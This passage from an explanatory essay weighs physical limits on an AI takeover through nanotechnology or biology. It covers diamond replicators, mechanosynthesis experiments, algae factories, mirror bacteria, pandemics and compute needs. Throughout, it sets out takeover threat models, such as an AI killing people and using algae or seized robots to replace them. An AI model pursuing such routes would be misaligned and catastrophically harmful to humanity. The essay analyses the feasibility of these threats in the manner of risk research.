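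The measurements partly support both sides. Another commenter found fracture toughness values of about 2 for ordinary diamond and 2 to 4 for bone, rising to as much as 20 where small cracks change direction. But a diamond engineered with a finer internal structure reached 26.6, so engineered diamond can be both harder and tougher than bone. bhauth cites tests in which diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, which is no better than strong wood of the same mass. Those films are far larger than a nanomachine, though, and smaller crystals have room for fewer flaws.

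A physicist in the same discussion gave the most useful estimate, that an ideal carbon composite would outperform bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. If so, Yudkowsky is right that better materials are possible, but the gain is far smaller than the hundredfold gap between individual bonds suggests.

The strongest material isn't obviously the best material for a replicator. The review *All but diamonds* describes low flexibility and an inability to adapt as the trade-off for diamond's permanence, whereas bone, silk and shell tolerate defects or repair themselves. titotal's chemist correspondent pointed out that a cell can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, but a broken diamond part would have to be taken apart atom by atom, which would take much more energy. Repair and recycling could easily matter more than strength for a machine that has to maintain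 and copy itself.

### Could a diamond machine copy itself?

bhauth's most serious objections concern manufacture. In 2023 bhauth listed more than a dozen obstacles to "grey goo", an old name for runaway self-copying machines, and several of them combine into a dilemma about water. Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures requires highly reactive molecules, which would destroy any enzyme and which work only in a high vacuum. But in a vacuum, bhauth argues, the parts of such a small machine would stick together, and gas would leak in whenever the machine took in raw materials. In water the parts could move freely, but the machine could not make diamond.

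Cells would have difficulty making diamond, even though their enzymes can join carbon atoms, because each carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four others. Many reactions that join carbon atoms pass through a temporary double bond, which an atom that already has three fixed bonds cannot form. After hearing this, a commenter who had expected enzymes to be able to make diamond agreed that it would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible.

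Even a machine that could make diamond would have trouble reproducing. bhauth sees no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so a machine with a diamond shell could not easily open it to divide. The machine would also need flexible, enzyme-like parts for its other chemistry, and at room temperature these parts shake too much for a rigid arm to place anything accurately with them. bhauth concluded that the arms would only duplicate work that ordinary enzymes already do. Richard Smalley, a chemist who debated Drexler in the early 2000s, had similarly argued that controlling atoms requires "something very much like an enzyme". Yudkowsky thinks Smalley invented an unworkable method and refuted that instead of Drexler's.

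Thomas Kwa, a LessWrong user, similarly complained that several of bhauth's obstacles apply to designs Drexler never proposed, and that bhauth did not answer the counterarguments in *Nanosystems*. For example, Drexler's machines would hold molecules in position and push them together, so Kwa thought they might not need selective catalysts. bhauth replied that positioning a molecule removes only part of the energy barrier to a reaction, and that many reactions still need a catalyst to lower the rest. Another commenter objected that bhauth's case is a long chain of claims, most of which have to be true for the conclusion to follow. That is a fair criticism of an argument for impossibility, but anyone trying to build the machine faces a similar problem, because every step of at least one route has to work.

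Drexler's programme was less dependent on diamond than this dispute suggests. In *Engines of Creation* he praised the versatility of proteins and proposed custom-designed protein machines as the first step towards nanotechnology. He chose the designs in *Nanosystems* because he could analyse them with 1992 methods, not because he thought they were the best possible. One was a computer made of sliding diamond rods that block or release one another. His rough sketch of a robot arm would have needed millions of atoms, but according to the supplement, a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596.

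A commenter called Muireall raised a more technical objection to the rod computer, arguing that Drexler's figure for friction is already at the limit for flawless solid diamond, and that rods sliding against each other should do about a thousand times worse. More friction means more random jiggling, and an error of 0.7 nanometres is enough to spoil a rod's position. Muireall later accepted that the stops in Drexler's design would limit the rods' movement, and that a larger, slower version would eventually work, but doubted that it could compete with transistors. If Muireall is right, Drexler's performance figures are too optimistic, but a working machine of this kind is still physically possible.

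### What experimenters have actually placed

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to turn Drexler's ideas into a research programme. Their Nanofactory Collaboration planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis (making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning atoms or molecules) on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023.

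titotal surveyed the results that year and found almost nothing but theory. The basic difficulty is that a tool the size of a molecule cannot grip an atom and let go. It has to bond to its cargo, press the cargo against a surface until a second bond forms, and pull away in the hope that the right bond breaks. titotal compared this to laying bricks with gloves covered in superglue. In one simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond in four tries out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Freitas and Merkle's side later reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe.

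The collaboration's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurry images. It then switched to silicon and built an atomic switch that flips under mechanical force, but it never deposited any carbon. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope. titotal judged the field "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Yudkowsky said he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond mechanically.

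The field has since revived, again with Freitas and Merkle involved. In May 2026, they and other scientists at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface and measures a tiny current between them. Here, they instead moved a flat silicon chip over tall molecules that served as the needles. Each molecule was a small diamondoid cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top holding two carbon atoms and a protective iodine atom.

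To place a pair of carbon atoms, the team first used voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which left two reactive spots. They removed the iodine from a molecule, lined the molecule up with the spots, switched off the voltage and brought the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the distance between the two carbon atoms. Once a bond had formed, they pulled back, and the link to the germanium broke, leaving the carbon on the chip.

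This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team arranged nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. They also made four-carbon chains by adding a second pair on top of the first. Success rates for the later steps in building two such chains side by side ranged from 84 to 97 percent, and the finished structures showed no change over days of observation. The chains are tiny, but they extend away from the surface, which is a start on the three-dimensional building that Moriarty had found missing.

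A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows that the outcome depends strongly on the surface and the tool. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 54 percent of attempts. The team then made a version with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. This version never left its carbon behind and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 163 attempts. The team used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms. So chemists can control which bond breaks, at least on silicon, and titotal's superglue problem is not a fundamental barrier. The company is trying to commercialise the technique, has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories will have to repeat the work to confirm these success rates.

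This work is still very far from a replicator. The carbon placements took place in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C), although removing silicon also worked at 77 kelvin. Neither team built on diamond. Chemists had to make the molecular tools in advance, and each carbon pair used up one tool. The work is also slow because the operators take a new image after every 50-picometre step. By contrast, Drexler projected more than a million operations per second for each device.

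Accuracy would also have to improve. Building something the size of the 2,596-atom arm two atoms at a time would take about 1,300 placements. The failure rate would have to fall from about 1 in 15, the current rate for a first pair, to about 1 in 1,900 for an even chance of finishing without a mistake. A machine that could correct its mistakes would need less accuracy, and Blue and colleagues made a start on correction by removing a stray silicon atom.

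None of these shortcomings is physically impossible to overcome, and even titotal does not claim otherwise. Asked about a superintelligence's prospects, titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at between 0 and 10 percent, but was more than 95 percent confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria could exist if the designer could use any material. The Ottawa experiments should raise the diamondoid estimate a little, since they show that the basic operation works. But they took place inside a large vacuum chamber that people built and maintain. A diamond machine operating in air or blood would have to make and maintain its own vacuum, and no experiment has answered bhauth's objections to that.

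## Living replicators: does a takeover need anything better than a cell?

Suppose Cannell is right that no machine will ever copy itself using much less energy than a bacterium does. His conclusion that the nanotech route to takeover fails (step 4) still requires the premise that an AI has no decisive advantage over humanity if it can build nothing better than a living cell. Cells already do much of what Yudkowsky asks of his diamondoid bacteria. They copy themselves, spread through air and water, and some live on sunlight.

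### Algae as ready-made factories

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes algae, Yudkowsky's favourite example, as self-copying, solar-powered factories about a micron wide. Their ribosomes assemble whatever protein a strand of messenger RNA specifies, and proteins can make things out of other materials, such as the mineral in bone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that general-purpose microscopic factories are plainly possible and that biology sets only a lower bound on what they can do. An AI might use ribosomes in ways people haven't learned to, or use them to build something better.

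They compare this reasoning to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated that at 100 atoms per bit, all the world's books would fit into a speck a two-hundredth of an inch wide. Feynman knew this density was possible because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. But a lower bound of this kind doesn't show how soon engineers will reach it. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is several times wider than Feynman's speck and holds a fifty-seventh as much.

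In the December 2023 discussion about diamond and protein, a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky illustrate the danger with engineered pandemics instead, since people find them easier to believe. Yudkowsky answered that pandemics can't be substituted in his argument, because they would kill the people who run the AI's computers without replacing them. The AI would first have to take over something like algae and get them to build enough computing hardware for it to run on after the humans die. He also worried that talk of pandemics makes people imagine a film in which the survivors hunt down the AI, whereas he expects everyone to simply fall over dead.

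Cannell's claim has little bearing on the first half of this plan, because repurposed algae would still be cells and would not have to outperform biology. He would call them weak nanotech, or bioengineering. The claim does bear on what the algae would build. If he is right about computing as well as cells, the hardware they built could not be vastly more efficient than the best that exists now, and anything resembling brain tissue would be slow. But an AI whose only goal was to survive without people could manage with hardware no better than today's.

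The ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If algae store 1 percent of it, as a field crop does, they collect 2 watts per square metre. Cannell estimates that one brain's worth of computing takes 10 kilowatts on current chips, which would require roughly half a hectare of algae, before any losses in turning the algae into electricity. A hundred thousand such brains would need 500 square kilometres. Ten billion, the number Cannell uses, would need about a tenth of the Earth's surface, so the energy objection is serious only if the AI has to be that large. Algae could grow fast enough in principle, since a gram that doubled daily would weigh a million tonnes after 40 days, but in practice they would run short of light and iron well before then.

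The weak point of the plan is manufacturing. Nobody has shown that algae could build a computer, and making a processor is very different from making bone. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a designer that thinks at least 10,000 times faster than people and would lose little time to physical experiments. Their assumption may be wrong, but the Landauer limit doesn't disprove it.

Other commenters proposed ways for an AI to become independent without new biology. It could wait until people had filled the economy with semi-autonomous robots and then take control of them, or it could keep a small human workforce alive and dependent on it while they built the first automated factories. These routes need no nanotechnology, so Cannell's argument about cells doesn't affect them. But they would be less sudden than Yudkowsky's scenario, because somebody has to build the robots first.

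### Epidemics and the "efficient market"

Killing people is a separate problem from replacing them, and epidemics show that killing doesn't require superior efficiency. *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom?* points to COVID-19. If living things already exploited every opportunity, leaving no room for new competitors, the pandemic should not have happened. The virus had no thermodynamic advantage over the viruses already in circulation, but it spread because people had little immunity to it.

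Cannell's "efficient market" reply treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a minor blip. That is right about the scale, since the disease killed well under 1 percent of the world's population. But a market is efficient only for opportunities that its participants have had time to find. Although natural selection has had billions of years to improve the machinery of copying, it has had no time to adapt a host to a pathogen that is new to it.

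His other reply is that an unaligned AI would prefer a quiet takeover. This is a claim about the AI's motives, so its strength doesn't depend on how efficient cells are.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. No one has made one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) described mirror life as still strictly hypothetical.

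A mirror bacterium is a useful test of step 4 because it would have no thermodynamic advantage. Given suitable food, it would work exactly like its ordinary twin. Any advantage would come from other organisms' defences being poorly suited to it. Cannell's efficient market has also never included such a competitor, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

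One participant in the thread on nanotech and biotech dismissed mirror cells as harmless. Citing conversations with several molecular biologists, they wrote that ordinary digestive and immune systems can still break these cells down, though less efficiently, and that the geneticist George Church's early speculation to the contrary didn't hold up. Cannell himself grouped mirror cells with new viruses as a danger from ordinary biotechnology that his argument did not cover.

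Church was later one of 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). They wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They worry that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If immune systems failed to clear mirror bacteria, the bacteria might multiply unchecked in a wide range of animals and plants without any special adaptation to their hosts.

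Outside the body, the viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They said their analysis was necessarily uncertain and the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, but recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

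Some specialists think the danger is overstated. In slides published by the US National Academies, one sceptic called the probability of catastrophe "likely much lower than has been argued" and wanted much more research before anyone considered a moratorium. In one experiment in the slides, an ordinary bacterium grew far worse on mirror-image food, a stand-in for a mirror bacterium living on normal food, though the speaker called this example extreme. Many single-celled predators swallow whatever they catch, regardless of its handedness. Some of the body's antimicrobial molecules work mainly through electric charge, and the specialised tools that ordinary germs use to attack human cells would not work in mirror form.

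These points weaken the case for a worldwide catastrophe but don't refute it. A population grows whenever its members multiply faster than they die, so a slow-growing bacterium can still spread if very little kills it. In reply to similar doubts, a defender of the warning argued that predators that catch a mirror bacterium may still be unable to live on it, because they lack the enzymes to digest most of its molecules. Whether weak defences would outweigh slow growth has to be measured, and there is little evidence so far on either side.

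David Manheim, who is not a biologist but had looked into the subject before, raised his estimate of the risk from effectively zero to about 10 percent in *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a December 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He stayed doubtful because several apparently unrelated uncertainties would all have to go badly, and because newly discovered dangers, such as grey goo, usually turn out smaller than people first feared. But he thought that if the risk is real at all, it is probably very large, because other mammals' immune systems would probably fail along with ours and nobody could protect every host species with antibiotics.

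Later assessments have mostly focused on prevention. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises the US government to start early on laws and treaties and to treat countermeasures only as limited backups. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop, records attendees' view that individual mirror molecules, as opposed to organisms, offer significant benefits and few risks. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Manheim had named detection as a gap in the original analysis, but he also warned that detection helps little without a plan for responding.

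So the thread's confident dismissal has not held up, though the catastrophe remains unproven. Even a small chance that the warning is right is a problem for step 4, because it means an organism no more energy-efficient than a common bacterium might do enormous harm. But mirror bacteria would not give an AI the kind of takeover Yudkowsky describes, since they would kill people but not make chips.

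### Using more energy

The remaining objection is that an AI can make up for inefficiency by using more energy. In a comment on Cannell's April 2023 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory" and then outcompete humanity. People spend very little of the energy they produce on running their own brains. Habryka thought that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement were available without making hardware any denser. The top of that range is impossible on Earth, since all the sunlight reaching the planet provides only about 16 orders of magnitude more power than the 20 watts a brain uses. But he suggested that the output of a single power plant would probably be enough.

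Steven Byrnes, the physicist who criticised Cannell's model of wires, made the same point about cost. He argued that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. That much power is 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell's figure for current chips is 10 kilowatts per brain, half as much power. Another commenter observed that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they release far less energy per kilogram than an antimatter bomb would.

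Cannell answered that Habryka's superintelligence would already be the size of a factory, and asked how much computing it needed. He estimated that ten billion brains would take 100 billion graphics chips, which nobody could make in the near term. One commenter called that number of brains at least 100,000 times too high. If that is right, the requirement falls to at most a million chips and a gigawatt of power, the output of one large power station. Chipmakers already sell more than a million such chips a year. The physical limits are the same in both cases, so the disagreement is about how much thinking a takeover requires.

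Byrnes's calculation covers electricity but not chips, and Cannell's better argument is about chips. He helps run a large marketplace for renting them, and he wrote in 2023 that an AI could not realistically rent or hack its way to even ten times as many as it started with. He also thought buying them would be too slow. A commenter asked why the discussion focused on training, since a finished model should need little power to run. Cannell replied that chips run large models less efficiently than they train them, and that a human-level AI would have to keep learning anyway.

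This is a reasonable case against a takeover within days by an AI that starts small, but it doesn't set a permanent limit. One of Cannell's critics offered to bet $1,000 that computing power per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years. If it doubles every two to three years, it will grow tenfold in seven to ten years, which is slow for a sudden takeover, though fast compared with progress in most industries. Cannell also expects enormous progress in hardware over the next few decades. He thinks this progress will make a sudden takeover harder, because people will have slower and mostly aligned AI systems on their side by the time any single AI could attempt one.
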